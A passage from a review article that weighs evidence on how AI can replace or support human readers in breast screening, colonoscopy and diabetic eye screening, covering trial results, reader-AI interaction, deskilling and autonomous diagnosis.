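The last row is calculated from the paper's counts. Sossavi and colleagues had warned that replacing a second reader "may simply shift effort to arbitration". Some effort did shift, but centre 1 would lose its whole saving only if an arbitration took as long as 18 ordinary readings. Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, and estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2. Applied to the counts in the table, the same assumption gives a reduction of about a third at both centres, so the published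 estimates may be too high. The saving is also less useful to a centre short of senior arbiters than to one short of ordinary readers.

In the study, arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in flagging cancers that were diagnosed later. Before arbitration, one person and the AI together had flagged 32% of the later interval cancers and 34% of the cancers found at the next screen, compared with 15% and 13% for two people. After arbitration, the AI arm had caught 8.8% and 8.1% of these cancers, and the human arm 5.9% and 5.5%.

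The arbiters had overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. The screening programme had originally found 13 of these cancers at that screen, another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screen. Specialists had recorded the tumour's location for 84 of the women. In 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place, so an arbiter who looked there had no cause to recall the woman. In the other 48, it had marked at least one tumour correctly, although in 20 of those it had also marked harmless spots.

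Earlier mammograms may explain some of these decisions. The program doesn't use them, but three quarters of the 93 women had them. In about two thirds of those cases, the arbiters said the earlier images had changed their decision. A spot that looks the same as it did three years earlier is usually, though not always, harmless.

The arbiters were usually right when they overruled the AI. They did so for 2,307 women without cancer, or about 25 for every cancer they dismissed. But their decisions limit what a more sensitive program can achieve. If people make the final decision, they will dismiss some of the cancers that only the AI catches, for the same reason that the first reader missed them.

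Two features of the study make its results hard to apply elsewhere. Google had used 10,000 past cases from each centre to choose the AI's threshold, so a centre that installs it with a standard threshold may get different results. Also, only 0.9% of the AI's training images came from Siemens machines, which make up 16% of the machines in the NHS screening programme. On Siemens images, the AI arm's sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower than the human arm's. That group included only 35 cancers, so the gap could be due to chance, but it is a reason for a hospital with Siemens machines to run its own test before using the AI.

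### AI added to two human readers

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women screened in 2023 by a live service in Aberdeen. The study used AI to look for cancers that human readers had missed. Two people read every mammogram as usual, with a third to settle disagreements, and none of them could see the AI's results. If they decided against recall but the AI flagged the mammogram, two or three senior readers reviewed it with the AI's marks visible.

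The AI flagged 1,345 women (12.4%) for this second look. Nearly two thirds of the reviews took less than 30 seconds. The senior readers recalled 55 women, and 11 of them had cancer. Ordinary double reading had already found 106 cancers. Seven of the 11 additional cancers were invasive. An arbiter had previously reviewed four of the 11 women and decided not to recall them.

The extra review caused four false alarms for each extra cancer found, fewer than the six or seven for second readers in the Dutch programme. But GEMINI had no comparison group for this step. The senior readers had instructions to recall women even for subtle changes, and a third look without AI might have found some of the same cancers.

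In practice, the scheme increased the workload by 6%. The savings in the paper come from simulations. In the main one, the AI replaces the second reader only if neither the AI nor the first reader sees a reason for recall. Otherwise a second person reads the mammogram. Combined with the extra review, this would have found the same 11 additional cancers, left the recall rate almost unchanged and reduced human readings by up to 31%. But the 31% figure assumes that one person does each extra review. In Aberdeen it took two or three people, which lowers the saving to 25% or 19%.

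The simulation also assumes that the first reader would have read the same way without a colleague reading after them. The analysis included only some of the women who attended. The AI never received the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, because old software logged the mammographers out after 30 minutes of inactivity. It couldn't read another 1,260 examinations that fell outside its intended use.

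The IT fault probably didn't bias the results, since recall and cancer rates were similar in the women it affected. It matters more as a warning about staffing. No woman missed a reading, because two people were reading every mammogram anyway, but if the AI had been the second reader, the service would have had to find people at short notice to read thousands of mammograms. The number of interval cancers wasn't yet known, because the three years of follow-up were not complete.

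The German study, PRAIM, is the largest of the four and the hardest to interpret. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each chose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI. The viewer labelled some examinations as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist passed an examination that the AI rated as highly suspicious. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one radiologist had used the viewer.

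Letting radiologists choose meant that the groups weren't alike. The AI rated 59.4% of examinations in the AI group as normal but only 53.3% in the control group, so the radiologists seem to have used the viewer more for easy cases. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the data according to the AI's rating and the set of radiologists who read the examination:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
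|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before weighting | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before weighting | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The weighting more than doubled the gain in detection and changed the AI group's recall rate from clearly higher to slightly lower. A larger gain in detection makes sense because easy examinations contain fewer cancers. But easy examinations should also lead to fewer recalls, so they can't explain why the AI group's recall rate fell after the correction. That fall presumably reflects which radiologists liked to use the viewer.

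Eisemann and colleagues tested their method with a pretend intervention that should have had no effect. It produced a difference of 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. This result does not rule out a bias large enough to account for much of the reported 17.6% gain in detection (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

Whether finding the extra cancers benefits women is also uncertain. The increase of one cancer per 1,000 women consisted of 0.4 invasive cancers and 0.6 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that in some women never spreads. The confidence interval for the increase in invasive cancers includes zero. The results cover detection and recalls but not interval cancers.

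There is more direct evidence that the alert had an effect. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 of the 2,233 examinations where it appeared, and doctors then diagnosed 204 cancers, about 12% of all those found in the AI group. The other radiologist would have caught some of these anyway. PRAIM is therefore reasonable evidence that AI can help two readers, but it can't show what happens when AI replaces one of them.

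### EDITH

Many of these gaps are the subject of EDITH, a British trial that plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. In November 2026, NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced that recruitment had started in Cambridge, the first site. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, sets out three arms:

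- In the control arm, two people read each mammogram.
- In the replacement arm, one person reads first, and the AI then acts as the second reader.
- In the triage arm, the AI reads first. One person reads the mammogram if the AI rates the likelihood of cancer as low, and two if it rates it as high. The readers know the AI's result.

In all three arms, disagreements go to human arbitration. In the triage arm, mammograms with a very high AI score always go to arbitration. The trial randomises clinic days rather than individual women, so everyone at the same clinic on the same day gets the same kind of reading. Women can opt out. The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says that each centre may begin with a short period in which two people read every mammogram and can also consider the AI's result, so that staff can check the system and get used to it.

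According to the registry entry, at least two human experts will make the "final decisions about cancer detection". This can only refer to decisions to recall, because if one reader and the AI both clear a woman, she gets a normal result after a single human reading.

The trial's design addresses several weaknesses of the earlier studies. The trial randomly assigns one AI product to each centre, and NHS England mentions four products, so the results won't depend on a single maker. Women whose mammograms the AI can't read stay in the analysis of the arm they were assigned to, so the results will describe the whole service. The limit on extra recalls is two per 1,000 women, whereas the London study's five-point margin for specificity would have allowed about 50 extra false alarms per 1,000.

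The target for cancer detection fits the question of dropping a reader less well. The investigators will look for at least one additional cancer per 1,000 women, the gain seen in MASAI. An AI arm could find as many cancers as two human readers, with far fewer readings, and still miss that target. A short-staffed service might welcome that result, provided that interval cancers didn't rise. But interval cancers are a secondary outcome in EDITH, and recruitment is due to end in November 2028, so a full three-year count can't be ready before late 2031.

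### At least one person on every mammogram

All of these studies kept human readers. The table shows the minimum number of people who would read any woman's mammogram and what would lead more people to read it.

| Study | Fewest human readers | What brings in more people | Change in human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One | The top AI score | 44% fewer |
| Warren and colleagues | One | Disagreement with the AI or, at one centre, any proposed recall | 46% fewer, before extra arbitrations |
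| GEMINI, as run | Two | AI wants a recall after two people have decided against it | 6% more |
| GEMINI, main simulation | One | The first reader or the AI wants a recall | 19% to 31% fewer |
| PRAIM | Two | Either radiologist is suspicious | None, by design |
| EDITH | One | Disagreement or, in the triage arm, a high AI score | No results yet |

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the examinations that the AI labelled as normal, but no woman in PRAIM was screened that way. In a press statement carried by AJMC, an American health-care publication, Jessie Gommers, the lead author of the MASAI paper, said that the trial "does not support replacing health care professionals with AI".

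A similar share of women received extra human review in each study, although the rules differed. About 10% of women in MASAI's AI group had a second reader. Arbiters looked at 11.6% of cases in the London study's AI arm, senior readers reviewed 12.4% in GEMINI, and a weighted 11.3% went to a consensus meeting in PRAIM's AI group. The workload falls because the other 90% or so of women have their mammograms read by one person, with no discussion.

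MASAI is the only one of the four studies that tested those single readings in practice. Its radiologists knew from the AI score that no colleague would read most of the mammograms after them. In the London study and GEMINI's simulations, the single reader had worked in an ordinary pair, and the investigators left the partner's reading out of the analysis afterwards. Staff of the AI's maker also co-wrote the London, Aberdeen and German papers, although the Aberdeen team did its analysis in a workspace that the company couldn't access. The evidence for one reader plus AI in screening therefore comes mainly from one good trial, with support from the other studies.

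A surgical team copying these designs would have difficulty identifying the cases that need a second person. In screening, teams can identify them by a score or by a disagreement between two readers, which is easy to detect because each reader says either "recall" or "don't recall". Software that draws a 3D model of a lung may give no score for how likely the model is to be wrong, and there is usually no second model to compare it with. A team could require a second reader for every patient with unusual arteries, but someone would first have to read the CT scan to identify those patients.

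## How does AI change the judgement of the person who remains?

The breast-screening schemes kept at least one person on every mammogram, but people don't necessarily read the same way once an AI reads too. Suppose the radiologist who finds 80 of 100 cancers alone works with algorithm B, which finds 12 of the 20 she misses. Together they find 92 only if she accepts all 12 flags and otherwise reads as she would alone. If she dismisses six of those flags, the total is 86. B also misses 17 of the 80 cancers she would find alone. If she also calls six of those normal because B didn't flag them, the total falls to 80, the same number she finds without AI.

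The remaining reader shows automation bias if she accepts the AI's wrong all-clear, and under-reliance if she dismisses its correct flags. She may also search less carefully because she expects the AI to catch whatever she overlooks. In that case she misses cancers without disagreeing with the AI, so a record of their disagreements would not reveal those misses.

### Second readers who overrule the AI

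*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested how radiologists treat a first opinion from an AI. The study used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial program each read the mammograms first and marked anything suspicious with a box. Four other radiologists then read all 220 cases with a first reader's boxes on screen, and could accept, dismiss or add to them. The boxes came from the AI in a random half of the cases and from a radiologist in the rest. Separately, the investigators revealed the first reader's identity in only half of the cases.

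The investigators set the AI's threshold so that it would find about as many cancers as the average radiologist. At that threshold, it raised many more false alarms.

| First reader | Sensitivity, first reader alone | Sensitivity, final decision | Specificity, first reader alone | Specificity, final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

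When the AI read first, the second readers removed many of its false alarms but hardly raised sensitivity. In 13 readings they dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked, but they never dismissed one that a radiologist had correctly marked. Based on the published counts, accepting the AI's mark in those 13 readings would have raised sensitivity to about 92%, slightly above that of two radiologists. The London arbiters also dismissed cancers that the AI had marked in the right place, so this kind of loss isn't limited to one experiment.

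Sossavi and colleagues also compared first readings that were equally right or equally wrong. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI, mainly because the second readers rejected its false alarms. Sossavi and colleagues attribute this to closer scrutiny of the AI, but the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Second readers rejected 63% of its false alarms on coarse, benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses, and 23 of its boxes contained only normal breast tissue.

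Knowing that the AI had read first seemed to help the second readers, who corrected an error 19.1% of the time when they knew this and 13.6% when they didn't. Distrust of AI can't fully explain the 13 dismissed cancers, because in six of those readings the second reader didn't know where the boxes came from. Too many false alarms in the same case, or badly placed boxes, could also lead a reader to dismiss a cancer.

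### Who answers first

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial that varied when doctors could use AI. Seventy American doctors worked through written cases based on real patients. They used a version of the language model GPT-4 instructed to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the doctor's and criticise both. One group could use the AI from the start. The other first answered with ordinary resources such as search engines, then gave the AI their answers and revised them. Graders marked each answer out of 19 without knowing where it came from.

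The unaided first answers scored 75% on average. Doctors who used the AI second scored 82%, those who used it first scored 85%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which carried only four of the 19 marks. Among doctors who used the AI second, the score for these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

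The result probably depends on how good the AI is. A doctor who sees its answer first may anchor on it, which helps if the AI is usually better than the doctor, as it was here, but would do harm if it were worse. The AI also gave a less independent opinion when it went second. In this trial, mentioned earlier, it often repeated the doctor's diagnoses despite instructions to analyse the case on its own first. The next steps it suggested included all of the doctor's in 52% of sampled cases when it had seen them, and in 24% when it had not. Software that only receives a scan can't copy a radiologist's opinion in this way, so the advantage of putting AI first may be smaller in imaging.

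### The two-sided test

Most studies of assisted clinicians ask whether they do better than unaided ones. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that this is half of the question. If T is the quality of the result when the two work together, H the quality with the human alone and A the quality with the AI alone, a team should keep the joint arrangement only if

average of (T − H) > 0 and average of (T − A) > 0.

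A team that wants a minimum improvement in return for the expense can replace the zeros with larger numbers. Both groups in the diagnosis trial pass the first part, scoring 82% and 85% against 75%. Neither passes the second, because the AI alone scored 87%, although its lead over the assisted doctors was not statistically significant.

Khosravi and Huo applied the test to two earlier studies, one of chest X-rays and one of melanoma, with 8,723 readings in six settings. Clinicians had judged the same cases with and without AI, stating the probability that the disease was present. The score is 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the disease was present and 0 if not. A clinician who says 80% scores 0.96 if the patient has the disease and 0.36 if not. The table gives the average gain of assisted clinicians, with standard errors in brackets.

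| Setting | Gain over clinician alone | Gain over AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no history | +0.0056 (0.0026) | −0.0175 (0.0055) |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | +0.0024 (0.0031) | −0.0143 (0.0063) |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | +0.0185 (0.0073) | −0.0246 (0.0091) |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | +0.0106 (0.0076) | −0.0157 (0.0073) |
| Melanoma, AI support | +0.0836 (0.0107) | −0.0206 (0.0108) |
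| Melanoma, AI with explanations | +0.0713 (0.0107) | −0.0328 (0.0108) |

In all six settings, clinicians assisted by AI performed better than unaided clinicians but worse than the AI alone. Two of the gains over unaided clinicians are too small to distinguish from zero. In the melanoma study, explanations of the AI's output had no visible benefit.

The consistency is weaker evidence than it seems because the six settings come from only two studies. The score also rewards accurate probabilities, which people are typically bad at giving, as Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. A radiologist who would send exactly the right patients for more tests can still lose points by saying 95% where 75% would have been accurate. The AI's lead may therefore be smaller when only decisions are compared.

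Once an arrangement is in use, a team sees only the joint result of the clinician and the AI. In an imaging program, the hospital can easily record the AI's own result by storing it before anyone opens the case. The unaided clinician's result requires someone to read a sample of cases without the AI. Khosravi and Huo propose choosing that sample at random, with a higher probability for cases whose unaided result is hard to predict and a lower one for cases that are expensive to repeat. To correct its estimate for these unequal probabilities, the team counts a case that had a one-in-five chance of selection five times.

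The method also allocates more of the budget to whichever comparison is closer to failing. In simulations where one comparison was clearly harder, it confirmed a truly better arrangement in 77% of runs, compared with 65% for a standard method. When the comparisons were equally hard, it did so in 39% of runs, compared with 44% for the standard method.

### When the pair beats both

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out when a pair passes the two-sided test, which they call synergy. Suppose that whenever the clinician and the AI agree, their shared answer is the final decision. The pair's decision can then differ from the AI's only when the clinician overrules it, so the pair beats the AI alone exactly when correct overrulings outnumber wrong ones. Likewise, the pair beats the clinician alone exactly when the clinician's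 switches to the AI's answer are right more often than wrong.

If people sometimes abandon shared answers, both comparisons need an adjustment that adds the cases in which the final decision corrected a shared mistake and subtracts those in which it abandoned a shared correct answer.

Campagner and colleagues tested these conditions on seven sets of clinical readings. In each, clinicians gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and made a final decision. In the knee study, radiologists overruled the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, so their final decisions were less accurate than the AI's. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts. "Took up" is how often the final decision was correct when the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right. "Misled" is how often the final decision was wrong when the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong.

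| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Final decision | Took up | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |
| Risk of bleeding in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
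| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |

The pair beat both alternatives in three of the seven studies, and in all three the clinicians were at least as accurate as the AI to begin with. In the other four, the AI was better. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. Judging by their counts, though, clinicians in those four studies lost far more by rejecting correct advice. They accepted it in only 16% to 41% of the cases where they needed it, whereas clinicians who had been right at first withstood a wrong AI answer in 85% to 91% of cases. There is also an arithmetical reason for the pattern. The better the AI, the fewer of its answers are wrong, so clinicians must choose more carefully which ones to overrule just to break even.

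The most striking gain, in the spinal X-rays, comes from only 12 images. In 10 of the 14 readings where the orthopaedic surgeon and the AI had both been wrong, the surgeon's final decision was right, so the surgeon can't have been following the AI's answer. Looking again may have helped, but no comparison group took a second look without AI to test this. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may differ from those of a real program.

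### What reader studies leave out

These results don't justify removing the clinician wherever the AI alone scores higher. In the second-reader study, 39% of the women had cancer, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening. Even after adjusting for this, the estimated recall rates were 17% with a human first reader and 21% with the AI, several times those of a real programme. Sossavi and colleagues acknowledge that so many cancers may have made the readers more vigilant. A radiologist who sees hundreds of correct all-clears in a row may check the next one much less carefully, an effect that an experiment with so many cancers can't show.

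Reader studies also test a narrow task. In practice, someone who reads a chest X-ray for pneumonia is also expected to notice a broken rib or a misplaced tube. If an AI is tested only on pneumonia, missing these doesn't lower its score. In the diagnosis trial, someone had taken the history, examined the patient and chosen the tests before the AI received the case. The second-reader study excluded women with implants, previous breast surgery or poor images. Its readers also had no earlier mammograms, although these had often changed the London arbiters' decisions.

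These omissions make the AI alone look like a more complete service than it would be. They don't show that a clinician makes the narrow task more accurate. A team that keeps a person for the wider duties should check that the person performs them.

### Does unaided skill fade?

If AI changes how people read images, it may also affect their reading when it is switched off. The evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which doctors inspect the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected growths on the live video. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

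*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. In the second period, the date determined whether the software was on or off. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

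Loss of skill is one explanation, but other things changed too. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could have caused the fall. With the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. A change in workload or patients would lower the rate both with and without the software, but so would a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for, so this figure can't distinguish between the explanations.

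Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention. Budzyń and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, citing an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was on and a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. If attention is the problem, it could recover quickly once people stop expecting help, while a lost skill would need retraining.

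In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may reasonably shift effort from watching for growths to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills needed when the AI fails or misleads. As noted in another letter, the Polish detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are harder to see and can also lead to cancer. Replying to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

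A later study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
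| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding such a polyp after the AI's removal were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Norwegian study also measured a different outcome, used different software, and removed the AI permanently instead of switching it on and off by date. Together, the two studies make a large, general loss of skill less likely but don't rule out a moderate one. Neither shows what happens to people who have used AI for many years.

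### Design choices and their evidence

If the person is there to catch the AI's mistakes, the obvious safeguard is for them to read first and record a finding before opening the AI's result. The team then has an independent finding to compare with the AI's, and in the seven human-first studies, clinicians who started with the right answer mostly kept it. But reading first takes extra time, and people then ignore some correct advice from the AI. Everett and colleagues found better decisions on diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first, but their AI outscored the doctors by 12 points. A team whose software is less accurate than its clinicians has little reason to copy that order. For a lung model, reading first means following the vessels on the CT scan before opening the model, which loses much of the time the automatic method saves.

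Showing the AI's confidence can help people decide when to overrule it, but better calibrated scores may not help them more. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of all findings marked 70% are correct. Nalisnick and colleagues describe two sets of user studies on this. In one, people did better with scores that were skewed towards too much or too little confidence. In the other, scores helped whether or not they were calibrated.

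Showing the reader an accurate AI score doesn't guarantee better final decisions, possibly because the reader knows things the AI doesn't. A cancer score of 70% may be accurate on average for mammograms of a certain kind but far too high for a woman whose earlier mammogram shows the same harmless spot. The score would need to be reliable separately for the cases the reader finds reassuring and for those the reader finds worrying. A team should therefore test whether displaying the score improves final decisions.

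The argument for giving clinicians feedback on outcomes is stronger than the evidence. Clinicians can learn when to overrule an AI only by finding out which overrulings were right. Campagner and colleagues recommend tracking how often people correct the AI and how often they reject good advice, but they didn't test whether this changes anyone's behaviour. The second readers in the Strasbourg study received no feedback, so its results don't show whether feedback helps. In screening, readers can find out within weeks that a recall was wrong, but a cancer missed because the reader trusted an all-clear may take years to appear. Feedback limited to recalls could therefore teach readers to dismiss more flags without showing them which of the dismissed flags were cancers.

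Advice on training also lacks proof. Campagner and colleagues suggest practising on examples of AI errors and on staged disagreements, but they did not test this. The second readers in the Strasbourg study had a 30-minute session and a one-page summary of the AI's common failures, and still dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the training helped.

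Results for beginners are mixed. In the Norwegian study, inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while they used AI, but their apparent improvement afterwards disappeared once the analysis accounted for which endoscopist did each examination. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of only six people, reports better later performance among endoscopists who trained with AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. No trial described here tested whether such practice preserves skill, but the audits would at least give a team its own figures for unaided work, which it needs for the two-sided test anyway.

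## Can an AI result stand with no human reader at all?

Autonomous software can rule disease out, giving a patient a normal result when nobody has looked at the image. It can also rule disease in, sending a patient with a positive result to a specialist before anyone has checked it. Some systems do both, and wrongly ruling disease out has different consequences from wrongly ruling it in.

If the software wrongly rules disease in, the specialist who sees the patient usually discovers the mistake. The patient has an unnecessary appointment and some worry, and if this happens often, the clinic fills with healthy people. If the software wrongly rules disease out, nobody is due to check, so the mistake may surface only when the patient has symptoms or another test. A service can therefore count wrong referrals from its ordinary records, but it needs a deliberate search to find wrong all-clears.

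### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and early treatment can prevent blindness. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Staff at a primary care office take two photographs of each eye, and the software reports on their quality and on whether the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the two possible results are referral to an eye specialist and rescreening in 12 months.

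The authorisation rested largely on a trial run by the maker, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images, and three expert graders at a specialist centre supplied the reference standard. For the 819 people with both results, the counts were:

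| | More than mild retinopathy | None or mild | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Rescreen in 12 months | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The 65 people referred unnecessarily would have seen a specialist, who could correct the error, but the 25 wrongly cleared would have waited a year. Those 25 make up 4% of everyone cleared. The share would be closer to 3% in an ordinary clinic, because the trial recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes. Most of the missed disease was moderate. The software referred all 16 people with the most advanced form, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed a threat to their sight.

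After correction for the extra recruitment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. The sensitivity target was 85%, but the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the true figure could be below the target. An almost identical version had reached 97% in a laboratory study, where the experts judged the same photographs as the software. The ten-point drop is a good reason to distrust accuracy figures from stored images.

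No ophthalmologist examined the same patients. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists looking directly into the eye found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Those studies used the same grading scale but different patients. They also report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. For many patients, the alternative to the software is no examination, so a system that is worse than two expert readers could still prevent blindness. In England's screening programme, people already double-read the photographs, so replacing them with a less accurate system would carry more risk.

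### The limits on the authorisation

Some photographs are too poor for the software to read. Of 852 people with a completed expert grading, 33 got no result from the AI, and 10 of those 33 had more than mild retinopathy. In its decision text, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA tells clinics to retest or refer such patients immediately. Sending all 33 home as normal would have lowered sensitivity in the trial from 87% to 83%. Referring all of them would have raised it to 88%, but 23 of the referrals would have been unnecessary.

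Unreadable images don't affect all patients equally. Seventy-three people lacked a usable AI result or a reference grading. Nearly half of them had a lens that was clouded or impossible to assess, compared with 10% of the other participants. Black participants made up 47% of this group and 28% of the rest. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but simply comparing Black participants with everyone else in their counts gives a p value of about 0.001. For many of the 73, the expert grading failed, so the software may not be responsible. A clinic should still find out which patients have images the software can't read, because those patients will continue to depend on scarce specialists.

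The software also checks for only one disease. In the trial, it did not refer 6 of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of 26 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration, another cause of sight loss. A person grading the photographs might have mentioned these signs. The FDA text warns patients not to rely on the software for any other disease and advises separate glaucoma checks. It also limits the software's use to one camera model and to adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

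The system, now called LumineticsCore, is used at more than 1,000 clinics by its maker's count, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The same review notes that the maker accepts liability by contract, which is unusual. A newer version uses a cheaper handheld camera and one photograph per eye, which covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a separate study of this version, which the maker funded at eight primary care sites instead of relying only on the 2018 trial.

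Other companies have followed. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises a study in which a rival system, EyeArt, detected 95.7% of the retinopathy that needed referral in 30,405 English screening episodes. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reports three pivotal studies of a third system, AEYE-DS, covering more than 1,200 patients. As with IDx-DR, some of the investigators worked for the maker.

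Autonomous AI may improve access more than accuracy. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* also describes a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100%. But the paper notes that a system gets no continuing feedback on its mistakes when no clinician reads the images.

### Keeping one specialist on every photograph

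In a service that already has two readers, the software can take over one of the readings and leave the other to a person. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, using 6,904 stored retinal photographs from a hospital in Seoul. The AI and one retina specialist each judged the image, and a second specialist's opinion settled any disagreement. For diabetic retinopathy, the results were as follows, with the missed images calculated from the published sensitivities:

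| Who reads | Human readings per image | Diseased images missed, of 538 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 37 |
| AI and one specialist, with a second to arbitrate | 1.02 | 17 to 22 |
| Two specialists, with a third to arbitrate | 2.01 to 2.02 | 14 |

The maker had set the operating point in advance, on other images, to give a sensitivity of 99%. At that sensitivity the AI should have missed about five of the 538 images, but it missed 37. Baek and colleagues suggest that different patients and cameras, along with strict expert labels, explain the gap. An autonomous service using this operating point would have passed all 37 as normal.

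Arbitration removed 65 to 70 of the AI's 72 false alarms for diabetic retinopathy but corrected only 17 to 20 of its 37 misses. A miss is corrected only if the first specialist sees the disease and the second agrees, and either may overlook subtle disease. For retinal vein occlusion, a blocked vein in the retina, the AI flagged 327 diseased images but also 492 healthy ones, nearly all of which the specialists would have dismissed. If the AI's result had led straight to referral, healthy images would have outnumbered diseased ones among the referrals by three to two.

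The difference between the AI-supported and all-human arrangements in the table was not statistically significant. The study probably overstates the specialists' performance, because their first opinions helped to create the reference standard. It also combined opinions the readers had recorded separately, so it can't show how specialists would behave if they knew the other reader was a machine. Two of the four investigators worked for the AI's maker.

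### Normal chest X-rays

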